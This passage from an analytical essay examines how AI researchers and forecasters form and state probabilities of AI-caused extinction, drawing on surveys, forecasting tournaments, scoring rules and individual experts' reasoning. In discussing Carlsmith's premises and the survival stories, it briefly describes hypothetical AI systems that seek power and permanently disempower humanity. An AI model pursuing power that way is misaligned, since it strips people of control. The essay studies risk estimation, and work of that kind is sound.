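When experimenters ask for a probability instead of a guess, the effect of desire mostly disappears. Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, showed people a two-coloured grid or a jar of beads and asked for the probability of randomly drawing a particular colour. The estimates were no higher when that colour won money than when it lost money. People rated good outcomes as more probable than neutral ones in only about 30 per cent of some 1,300 judgments.

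Thirteen years later, the same psychologists looked for the effect in predictions of football matches. In *Predicting World Cup Results*, Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008) promised people money if a randomly chosen team won its next match. These people rated the team's chances higher than did people who had been promised money if the opponent won. A follow-up experiment suggested that the promise had drawn their attention to the team, and that desire was not needed to explain the result. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed the literature and found little evidence that wanting an outcome directly raises its estimated probability. It also discusses ways in which desire might make people less optimistic.

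Harris objects that the largest prizes in the grid experiments were worth about $20, which is unlikely to stir much feeling. He also objects that the analysis treated desirability as a single scale from bad to good, so it could miss a tendency to overestimate the probability of both large losses and large gains. He therefore ran four studies with more emotional good outcomes, but found no wishful thinking either. This agrees with the asymmetric-cost explanation as he understands it, because he does not count missing out on something good as a cost. Weber thinks underestimating the probability of a good outcome is costly too, because confidence can help bring the outcome about.

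Evidence from sports fans is harder to explain away. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, collected predictions throughout a season and rewarded accuracy. People were too optimistic about the teams they liked, and their overoptimism was as strong after four months as after four weeks. After comparing different preferences and match-ups, the researchers concluded that desire was the cause.

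Bar-Hillel and Budescu suggest that optimism outside the laboratory may come from "an unbiased evaluation of a biased body of evidence". A fan reads more about his own team, and mostly the good news. Similarly, an analyst who looks for routes to disaster finds more of them. Experiments that hold the evidence fixed can't detect this influence because participants can't choose what to look at.

### Telling a shifted credence from a shifted report

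Suppose someone looks at an orchard in which half the trees are poisonous and puts the chance of poison at 54 per cent. She may believe that figure, in which case the costs of error have altered her credence. Or she may believe the chance is 50 per cent and report a higher number for the girl's safety, in which case they have altered only her report.

Harris thinks severity probably changes the credence itself. The participants who wrote to the experimenters afterwards asked only how accurate they had been, which would be odd if they had knowingly exaggerated. He also cites a bargaining experiment by Bottom and Paese, in which buyers and sellers of a truck privately wrote down their opponent's limit price. Their estimates were skewed in their own favour, although the opponent never saw them and they had nothing to gain by misreporting. When the real limits were revealed, some people still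 believed their own estimates and decided that the opponent was lying. This is only indirect evidence about someone who gives a stranger a probability, because these participants were estimating a price while negotiating for themselves.

A bet would be a more direct test. The experimenter could offer the woman in the orchard a choice between £10 if a randomly chosen tree is poisonous and a lottery ticket with a 52 per cent chance of £10. If her credence is 54 per cent, she should bet on the tree. If it is 50 per cent and she has added 4 points for safety, she should take the ticket, because her choice can't protect anybody. Paying her according to her Brier score would serve the same purpose.

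Paying people for accuracy can also distort their estimates. In an experiment by Paul Slovic, participants estimated the probability that they were drawing chips from each of several bags, some of which would lose them money. When he also paid for accuracy, some participants deliberately overstated the probability of the losing bags as insurance, so that the accuracy payment would make up part of any loss. The test therefore works only if the person has no other money at stake on the event.

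This method does not work for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the winnings or pay the penalty. An experimenter could use smaller AI accidents that people can check within a year or two, but a person might be candid about those and still exaggerate the risk of extinction. The experimenter could also ask for the same probability twice, once in private and once as advice to a legislator. Different answers would show that the reported probability changed with the audience, but matching answers would not prove that the costs of error had no effect on the person's actual credence.

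Across five studies, *Behaving Optimistically* varied how desirable an uncertain outcome was and measured how people prepared for it, instead of asking what they expected. Preparation is harder to fake than a stated probability, but it depends on the stakes as well as on how likely people think the outcome is. An experimenter could infer that probability from preparation only if what people stood to gain or lose by preparing were the same in every condition.

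### From the orchard to AI specialists

None of the experiments described here used AI catastrophe as the outcome. The internet volunteers who judged the orchard typically spent two or three minutes on the task, whereas AI specialists have had years to think about their estimates, and many have defended them in public. Experience with probabilities may offer some protection, but professional weather forecasters also took "likely" to mean a higher probability when the event was common.

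The orchard task also leaves very little to judgment, because a patient person could find the answer by counting the trees on the screen. An AI specialist has no such display and may find a wide range of probabilities defensible. If Weber is right that people shift their estimates by dwelling on some of the values that seem possible, a wider range leaves more room for the shift. The direction of the shift is also uncertain, because specialists disagree about which mistake is worse. So nobody can correct a p(doom) by subtracting the 3 to 5 points found in the orchard task.

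Researchers could test the asymmetric-cost explanation on specialists. If it is right, an expert who thinks new rules could still prevent a catastrophe should state a higher probability than one who has seen the same evidence and finds it equally alarming, but thinks nothing can now be done. The first expert is in the position of the person advising the farmer about his fence, while the second is more like the person watching the bomber.

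## What surveys and forecasting tournaments show about AI risk probabilities

Thousands of AI researchers have stated a probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable, and some forecasters have done so in a tournament with cash prizes. Unlike the orchard experimenters, the people running these exercises did not vary the costs of error. The answers can still show whether people treat the question as one about their credences. A credence should stay the same when somebody rewords the question, obey the rules of probability, and change when relevant evidence arrives.

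A number inflated for moral reasons could pass all of these tests. An expert who multiplies her odds of catastrophe by 10 would turn a credence of 0.05 into a report of 0.34. If new evidence then doubled her odds, her credence would rise to 0.095 and her report to 0.51. The reported odds would also double, so she would appear to follow Bayes' rule perfectly. Her reports for catastrophe and no catastrophe would still add up to 1. Passing the tests is therefore weak evidence that the costs of error had no influence. Failing them is more informative, because it suggests that people have no settled credence to report.

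### One question in several wordings

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They reached 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 per cent. They offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views on AI risk would be no more likely than others to accept. Korzekwa and colleagues report in the peer-reviewed version that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is some evidence against response bias, but worried people may still have been more likely to respond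 within each group.

Each participant saw one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

| Event in the question | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

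The second row is a problem because extinction through loss of control of advanced AI is one way that AI advances could cause human extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet it received the higher mean and median. The means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, calculated from the published figures, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the loss-of-control question also received the higher estimates in the 2022 survey. Nobody saw both questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but two random groups of researchers with settled, coherent credences should not produce this pattern. Perhaps mentioning loss of control reminded people of a route to disaster they would otherwise have overlooked.

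The answers to the third question are lower than those to the first, as they should be, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance. Taken at face value, the two means imply that almost nine tenths of the total risk from AI falls within a hundred years. Some researchers may believe that, but others probably gave little thought to the hundred-year limit.

Grace and colleagues also asked almost all the participants a broader question. They had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100 per cent among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the latter. Extremely bad outcomes received a mean of 9 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent for extinction or disempowerment in the first row of the table. For both averages to reflect their views accurately, researchers would have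 to think AI more dangerous if it never reaches that level. More likely, people assign a bad outcome a lower probability when they must divide a fixed total among several outcomes than when they estimate it separately.

The median was 5 per cent both times, which Grace and colleagues take as a sign of consistency, but a minority of high answers pulls the mean above it. This affects how the results can be used in the way Jeffrey proposed. A legislator who treats AI as unsafe when the risk over the next hundred years exceeds 10 per cent would act if she used the mean of 14.4 per cent, but not if she used the median. The survey does not determine which she should use.

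Wording also affected answers about dates, where dread has less influence. Some participants gave the year by which they saw a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task, and others gave the probability for certain years. The 50 per cent date was 17 years away by the first method and 34 years away by the second. When the question was about all occupations instead of all tasks, the combined date moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two achievements are nearly the same.

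The largest effect of this kind came from members of the public. Grace and colleagues report that when Ezra Karger and his co-authors asked college graduates in different ways about the existential risk from AI, the answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, roughly the difference between 5 per cent and 1 in 20 million. The estimates were much lower when people first saw example odds for other improbable events. The examples may have reminded people how small a probability can be, or simply pulled their answers downwards. Grace and colleagues suggest that training in mathematics might partly protect AI researchers from this effect, and note that participants who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers.

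### Changes between surveys

If the answers are credences, they should change with relevant news. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the date by which the researchers gave even odds of machines that can do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Their answers on extinction barely changed. The mean for the first wording went from 15.7 to 16.2 per cent, and the median stayed at 5. But the mean for extremely bad outcomes in the broader question fell from 14 to 9 per cent. Faster progress need not make AI more dangerous, so any one of these changes could be reasonable. It is harder to think of news that would lower the probability of extremely bad outcomes by a third and leave the probability of extinction unchanged.

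AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial press, gives the main results. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received responses to about a tenth of them, and analysed the answers of 1,580 people. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the mean was 18.3 per cent and the median 10 per cent. Across all three wordings, the mean among 1,489 people was 18.2 per cent, with 51 per cent of them putting the probability at 10 per cent or more and 26 per cent at 25 per cent or more. The survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

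The median on the general question doubled in about a year, while the mean rose by only 2 percentage points. The doubling is less dramatic than it sounds because people like to answer in round numbers. If few of them choose anything between 5 and 10 per cent, the median jumps from 5 to 10 as soon as half the sample says 10 or more. In 2023, between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents already did, depending on the wording.

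The disagreement among researchers is much larger than the change. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles for the 2024 survey as 1, 10 and 25 per cent, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. But this spread doesn't show that any one person's estimate is unstable, since the quartiles could be the same even if everyone in the sample had a firm credence.

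### Definitions, periods and assumptions

Some apparent disagreement about AI risk arises because experts are answering different questions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, 272 experts could revise their answers after seeing the group's. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10 per cent chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030, but losses of $100 billion were enough to count as catastrophic. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its own panel of AI experts about a far worse event, which its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines as a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts put the chance of this at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. A newspaper could report either study as experts' estimate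 of AI catastrophe by 2030, although the figures differ by a factor of more than 30.

People may also make different assumptions about what governments will do. An expert who expects strict regulation can give a low probability of disaster and still think that unregulated AI would be very dangerous. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the general AI Impacts question for an audience at Harvard and added a remark about AI advancing "unimpeded". Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5 per cent. The added remark is only one possible reason for the high figure, since people chose to attend, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years after the AI researchers.

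This ambiguity makes the asymmetric-cost explanation harder to test on specialists. If the explanation is right, an expert who thinks new rules could still prevent a catastrophe should state a higher probability than one who thinks they could not. But if the first expert also expects governments to adopt those rules, her honest estimate should be lower. A fair test would have to ask both experts for the probability under the same assumption about regulation.

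### A tournament with prizes

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on surveys by giving participants time to think, people to argue with and incentives to be careful. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the project, called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the participants were 89 experts on various dangers and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They worked in teams, explained their forecasts and read each other's arguments. Besides rewarding accuracy, the institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants would say.

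The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to fewer than 5,000 people. The extinction medians in the second row come from Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a secondary source.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
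| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Both groups considered extinction less probable than a catastrophe, as coherence requires. The participants answered both questions in the same exercise and had months to notice a contradiction, whereas the AI researchers each saw only one extinction question. Careful elicitation seems to help people give consistent probabilities.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says the original hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' forecasting skill would together produce a consensus. After four months, though, the experts' median for extinction was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Individual forecasts differed far more than the medians did. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts 163 of the forecasts into annual risks. Even with everyone who answered zero left out, the 5th percentile corresponds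 to a risk of about 1 in a million over the whole period to 2100, and the 95th to about 37 per cent.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked 38 short-term questions from the tournament. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did equally well overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters underestimated it most, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters had given the AI progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent for experts.

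This is some reason to trust the experts more about the speed of AI progress, but a much weaker reason to prefer their 3 per cent estimate for extinction to 0.38 per cent. Someone who assigns high probabilities to every dramatic claim about AI, whether from insight or from alarm, will score well when AI improves quickly. Telling the two apart would require questions that alarmed and accurate forecasters would answer differently, such as whether an AI accident of a given size will occur by a given date.

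### Why scoring fails for extinction

Forecasting tournaments pay for accuracy partly to keep other motives from influencing the answers. Under a strictly proper rule such as the Brier score, a forecaster who cares only about her prize does best by reporting her credence, even if she is terrified of the event or works for a company that would like a low figure. In effect, the organiser replaces the real costs of error with small artificial ones designed to favour honesty. The method relies on the forecaster caring more about the prize than about any effect her answer might have on the world.

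For extinction it breaks down completely. Suppose the organiser will pay A − Br² if humanity survives, where r is the probability of extinction she reported and A and B are fixed sums. The Brier rule also specifies what she should receive if humanity dies out, but she would not be there to collect it. If her credence in extinction is p, her expected payment is

(1 − p)(A − Br²).

The expected payment is largest when the reported probability r is 0, whatever the forecaster's actual probability p is. In the weighted-penalty formula from the discussion of one-sided penalties, r = wp/(wp + 1 − p), extinction sets the weight w to 0. A rule meant to count both errors properly therefore ignores underestimates of the risk, and a forecaster who cared only about the payment would report no risk at all. Most of the tournament's participants clearly did not reason this way, or the medians would have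 been zero. If they reported honestly, they did so for some reason other than the payment.

Waiting would not help much either. If humanity survives to 2100, a 3 per cent forecast of extinction will have a Brier penalty of 0.0009 and a 0.38 per cent forecast a penalty of 0.000014. Survival would favour the lower forecast by a likelihood ratio of only 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03. Unlike extinction, a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave people to settle bets on it, although the money might be worth little to them.

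The organiser can pay bonuses for predicting other participants' forecasts as soon as everyone has answered, but these bonuses reward accuracy about the answers rather than about the risk. To earn one, a forecaster who puts the risk at 10 per cent but expects the experts' median to be 3 per cent should write 3 per cent. If fear had inflated the experts' answers, an accurate prediction of them would be inflated too.

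Readers can easily confuse the two kinds of forecast. The institute did so itself when it launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025. It had asked panellists to predict one another's answers about the pace of AI progress, and it misreported the results. After readers spotted the error, the institute corrected its report and the post *Introducing LEAP*. *A major flaw* criticises the same question because panellists had only slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 to consider, with no way to reject all three.

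The Forecasting Research Institute now also publishes forecasts of catastrophic risk by an ensemble of language models, and it regards the best models as nearly as accurate as superforecasters. The costs of error may still influence these forecasts, even though a model has no savings or children to protect, because the models learned from what people have written about AI risk. Nobody can score the models' extinction forecasts any better than a human's.

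### Two groups who argued for weeks

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The project brought together 22 forecasters and experts with opposing views on AI risk and asked them to look for the sources of their disagreement. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a median probability of 20 per cent to an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved substantially towards the other.

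The participants had chosen a side in a public debate and probably knew most of the arguments already, and an argument one has already taken into account should not change one's credence again. So their resistance to argument doesn't show that something other than evidence determined their probabilities. They were also willing to say what would change their minds. They looked for questions that events will settle by 2030 and estimated how each answer would affect their probabilities. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 1 point of the 20-point gap. A disagreement that seven years of developments would hardly reduce looks like one about priors, which Pettigrew would expect even among perfectly rational people. Josh Rosenberg and his colleagues later published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

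The groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, including a collapse in population or wellbeing. The sceptics gave a median of 30 per cent and the concerned group 40 per cent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result as one of the project's surprises.

The forecasts also allow a rough test of whether error costs explain the gap. Suppose both groups have the same credences, but the concerned group multiplies its odds by a constant because it fears complacency more. The constant would have to be about 208 to turn 0.12 per cent into 20 per cent. It would also turn the sceptics' 30 per cent on the longer-term question into about 99 per cent, but the concerned group said 40. So a constant weight can't explain both answers. The weight could still vary, since an expert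 might see less point in warning about the year 2800, and the longer-term question covers more kinds of harm. But the simplest explanation is that the groups expect dangerous AI at different times.

### Agreeing that people should be concerned

In many surveys, respondents report whether they agree with a statement instead of giving a probability. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts about their familiarity with AI safety and their reactions to arguments for it. Of these, 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Agreeing with that statement means accepting a claim that is partly about what people ought to do. Rudner's argument applies to it directly, because whether a risk is high enough to deserve concern depends on how bad it would be to ignore it and on the downsides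 of concern.

The AI Impacts surveys show how much the acceptance threshold matters. In 2023, 58 per cent of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance, 38 per cent gave them at least 10 per cent, and about 10 per cent gave them at least 25 per cent. With these same probabilities, most of the researchers would have agreed that concern was justified if they had all shared a threshold of 5 per cent, but only about one in ten would have agreed if the threshold had been 25 per cent. In the 2024 survey, about three quarters of researchers put extinction or disempowerment at 1 per cent or more, so Field's 78 per cent could come from a similar group who think a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe is worth worrying about.

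Grace and colleagues asked participants how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, and 86 per cent considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern. Participants might have answered this way because they thought the scenario especially disastrous or especially likely, and the researchers state that they can't tell which from their results.

Opinions about policy are even weaker evidence of the probabilities people hold. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, only 35 per cent of AI Impacts' participants said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Researchers may now think a catastrophe more probable, but they may also have become less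 willing to accept a risk they always thought was there. Some of the difference could also come from the surveys having asked different questions of different people.

Field also found that experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were the least concerned. This resembles the finding that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities. Learning the arguments may raise a person's credence, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them.

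### What unstable answers leave open

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that stated values of p(doom) "launder vague intuitions and fears", though it does not accuse forecasters of meaning to mislead. It objects that no validated model or method supports the numbers, so a policymaker who restricts people's freedom because of them can't justify doing so to the public.

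The survey evidence supports the part about vagueness. Mentioning loss of control doubles the median, and a few examples of rare events can lower the public's estimates almost a millionfold, so many respondents can't have had a precise credence before the survey. They presumably put a number together when asked, from whatever came to mind. Such people can't supply the probability that Jeffrey's division of labour starts from, unless they report a wide range and leave the legislator to deal with it.

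The wording effects do not establish the separate claim that fear of underestimating the risk shapes people's answers. Extinction was equally terrible in every version of the question, so people who gave different answers had the same reasons to dread an underestimate. The versions differed in the mechanism mentioned, the form of the answer and the examples given. The surveys show that the evidence often leaves several numbers open, as Steel's argument requires, but habits such as choosing round numbers can determine which number people give just as well as values can.

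Showing that people with a high p(doom) favour slower development would not settle whether the costs of error shape their probabilities either. Jeffrey would predict this correlation because a higher probability justifies more caution, and someone who thinks that cautious people inflate their probabilities would predict it too. AI Impacts already assigns different question wordings to its participants at random, and it could distinguish the two explanations by also randomising the stated consequences of a mistake. Half of the researchers might read that a government will use their estimates to decide whether to impose a costly pause, and the other half that it will use them to decide whether to drop existing safeguards.

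## How individual experts reach and state their probabilities

Survey answers usually come without reasons, but some people have published the reasoning behind their number, including where they changed it and why. If an expert openly let the costs of error influence her estimate, her reasoning should include a remark such as "I went higher because an underestimate would do more harm". The accounts below come from people who chose to publish, so they can't show how common the habits they describe are.

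### Multiplying six premises

Carlsmith (2021) gives the most detailed account in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He asks how likely it is that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He splits the question into six claims and gives each a credence, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Claim | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
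| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform people at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
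| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

His reasons concern what is likely to happen. On the fourth claim, for example, he expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings and companies to want to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes, but he is pessimistic about international coordination. He would add a percentage point or two to the total for disasters that don't fit all six claims, a step he calls "especially unprincipled". He has also tried, hazily by his own account, to allow for two doubts: detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and the people he talks to most about AI are friends and colleagues who are far more worried about it than most. He doesn't give his credences without these doubts, so readers can't tell how much they lowered the total.

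Carlsmith mentions a cost of error once, in a footnote. He reports that his central estimate moves between about 1 and 10 per cent with his mood and the considerations on his mind, and that low and high inputs give totals from about 1 to 40 per cent. He adds that one might find the variation towards higher risk especially worrying, but he doesn't raise his estimate for that reason. Someone who finds the high values more worrying may still dwell on them, and in Weber's model of probability judgment, that is enough to raise an estimate.

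Because Carlsmith multiplies his credences, small shifts in each can change the result substantially. If dread had added 5 points to each of the first five, about as much as poison added in the first orchard experiment, the product would be 8 per cent instead of 5. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent, but he gave no reason for the change. Raising the first five credences to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 would be enough to produce it.

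In a later essay, Carlsmith discusses people who become much more worried about AI whenever a better model appears. That can make sense if the model surprised them, but a good Bayesian who now thinks a catastrophe improbable shouldn't be able to predict that she will become much more worried. Suppose her credence is 5 per cent and she thinks there is an even chance that the next model will raise it to 8 per cent. She must then expect it to fall to 2 per cent otherwise. If she expects her credence only to rise, it should already be higher.

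The sixth claim also brings an ethical judgment into the probability, but in a different way. Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord and treats an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. A reader who thought that AI systems might well build a good world after taking over could put the sixth credence at 50 per cent, which would lower the total to 2.7 per cent. Jeffrey would have no reason to object, because the reader is using values to help decide what counts as a catastrophe, not to judge how bad it would be to misjudge the chance of one.

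### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive AI. In the first, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy us. In the second, humanity bans the research. In the third, powerful systems have goals that lead them to leave us alone, and in the fourth, people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so they calculate the probability of destruction by multiplying the four chances of failure, each conditional on the earlier failures.

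| Outlook | Chance of each story, in order | Probability that humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and his co-authors argue that every survival story faces serious difficulties, which rules out the strong optimist's figures, and conclude that the probability of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". Someone who gives the first two stories a combined chance of 80 per cent can stay below 5 per cent only by giving the other two a combined chance of more than 75 per cent if the first two fail.

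The choice of framing has a large effect on this arithmetic, although no error cost enters it. Cappelen and colleagues count it as an advantage that their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who must explain how humanity will survive instead of merely criticising stories of destruction. They move the burden because stories of survival may be just as speculative as stories of destruction, not because one mistake would be worse than the other. A reader who distrusts every specific story about the future, and gives each one a 30 per cent chance, gets a risk of 0.07 per cent from Carlsmith's six claims and 24 per cent from the four survival stories, more than 300 times as much.

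Their 5 per cent also differs in scope from Carlsmith's. It covers a few thousand years, whereas his stops at 2070, and it counts near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as well as extinction. Calling 5 per cent "significant" also requires a threshold, which the calculation doesn't supply.

### Correcting an answer that seems too high

An author may distrust the product of his own multiplication. In 2025 a blogger who had just taken part in a live debate on AI risk gave credences to a series of reassuring claims, such as that AI won't try to conquer the universe, and calculated the chance that all of them would fail. According to his later account, the result was about 37.5 per cent, which seemed far too high to him. He multiplied it by 0.75 because earlier prophecies of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters gave very low figures, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials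 did not behave as if they were in danger. That left 3.38 per cent. (One version of the post goes from 30.63 to 2.76 per cent, using the same three factors.)

Before he began, he had believed the answer was between 1 and 5 per cent, and he warned readers that such a match can be a sign of confirmation bias. The three factors multiply to 0.09, so his answer could not have exceeded 9 per cent even if the first calculation had made doom certain. He called them Bayes factors, which multiply odds, but he applied them to a probability. Applying them to the odds turns 37.5 per cent into 5.1 per cent.

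A year later he repeated the exercise. His new product was 42.22 per cent, and he now thought that his earlier corrections had been a mistake. He dropped two of them altogether. He kept some deference to the superforecasters, whose median for a catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88 per cent, by giving their figure a weight of 60 per cent:

0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 42.22 = 17.42 per cent.

With the old factors, the answer would have been 3.8 per cent, so nearly all of the increase came from the new method rather than from news about AI. He admitted that the weight was largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale instead. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights gives about 4.9 per cent.

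All his stated reasons for these changes concern whose judgment to trust and what the historical record supports. He mentions the severity of a catastrophe only afterwards, when he says that the probability is high enough and the impact severe enough to deserve attention from policymakers. Jeffrey would also consider severity only at that stage. But the evidence left him a lot of freedom, since the choice between two ways of averaging changed his answer by a factor of more than three. If he had preferred to err on the side of alarm, he could have done so without giving any false reasons.

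### Hinton's two figures

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, has given his probability in several forms. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* records a 2023 exchange in which an interviewer asked him for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Hinton laughed and said it was between "naught percent and 100 percent". He added only that it was not inconceivable.

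By 2024 Hinton was willing to say more. *Sources for “You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are”* lists a remark from that year in which he put the existential risk at more than 50 per cent. He said he doesn't usually say this because other people think the risk is lower, and that 10 to 20 per cent takes into account the opinions of everybody he knows.

In a 2025 interview (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), he again gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will wipe us out, but this time he called the figure "just gut", based on the fact that people are still building these systems and are quite ingenious. He also called two positions extreme: the confidence of his friend Yann LeCun, a fellow AI researcher, that humans will stay in control, and the certainty of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that AI would kill everyone. TechSpot reported the same 10 to 20 per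 cent that year as his probability that AI will eventually take control away from humans. These are different outcomes, and the same number can be right for both only if losing control almost always leads to extinction.

The gap between more than 50 per cent and 10 to 20 per cent has at least two explanations. Hinton may believe the lower figure, having reduced the estimate his own reasoning supports because disagreement from informed people is evidence that he has made a mistake. Or he may still believe the higher figure and give the lower one because his colleagues would find it easier to accept. His words fit both explanations, since he said that he "actually" thinks the risk is above 50 per cent but called the lower range plausible in view of others' opinions.

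Deference explains Hinton's move from 50 to 15 per cent better than a belief that false alarms do more harm than false reassurance would. The move divides the odds by almost 6, so someone who saw only the two numbers might infer that he thinks a false alarm about 6 times as harmful. But he said in the 2025 interview that his main mission was to warn people how dangerous AI could be, and a wish to warn would normally push the figure up. He may also expect a moderate number to persuade more people, in which case his reason would concern his audience rather than AI.

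Even sincere deference can mislead a listener who consults several experts. Suppose Hinton's own reasoning leads him to 50 per cent and nine colleagues each arrive at 5. The average is 9.5 per cent, but it falls to 6 if Hinton first lowers his figure to 15 out of respect for the other nine. The listener has then counted the colleagues' opinions twice, and would have learned more if Hinton had given both his own estimate and the adjusted one, as he did in 2024.

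### Fixing the thresholds first

The risk analyst Aryeh Englander starts from the decision. Marcus, in *p(doom)*, quotes an email in which Englander writes that people care about such a number only "as it relates to specific decisions", because a higher probability makes them willing to sacrifice more to reduce the risk. In a comment below the essay, Englander sets out a procedure:

1. Find the probabilities at which the decision would change.
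2. Use data, models and expert judgment to get a plausible range.
3. If the whole range lies between two neighbouring thresholds, stop. If not, estimate whether further analysis would be worth its cost.
4. If it would, split the question into parts, much as Carlsmith did, and estimate those.
5. Repeat this for each part for as long as a better answer might change the decision.

If the thresholds were 10 and 90 per cent and every plausible estimate lay between them, arguing over whether the answer was 20 or 60 per cent would be pointless. Englander considers the first step, setting the thresholds, much harder than it looks because it requires deciding how much risk is tolerable.

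The third step can be calculated in simple cases. Suppose a legislator counts the loss from needless restrictions as 1 and the loss from a missed catastrophe as 9, so she favours restricting AI only if the probability of catastrophe is above 10 per cent. Suppose also that the evidence is equally likely to support a probability of 6 or 12 per cent. If she acts on the average of 9 per cent, she leaves AI unrestricted and expects a loss of 0.09 × 9 = 0.81. If she first learns from research which figure is right, she leaves AI unrestricted at 6 per cent, with an expected loss of 0.06 × 9 = 0.54, and restricts it at 12 per cent, with an expected loss of 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. The average is 0.71, so the research is worth up to a tenth of the loss from needless restrictions, ignoring any harm from delay.

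In Englander's method, the costs of error determine the thresholds and the amount of work, while the evidence determines the probability range. Jeffrey separates the two in the same way, but Englander's method sets the thresholds first, which could bias the estimate. An analyst who knows that the threshold is 10 per cent can see that lowering the top of her range from 12 to 9 would end the study and avoid an awkward decision. One remedy would be to have one group set the thresholds and another estimate the probability without knowing them.

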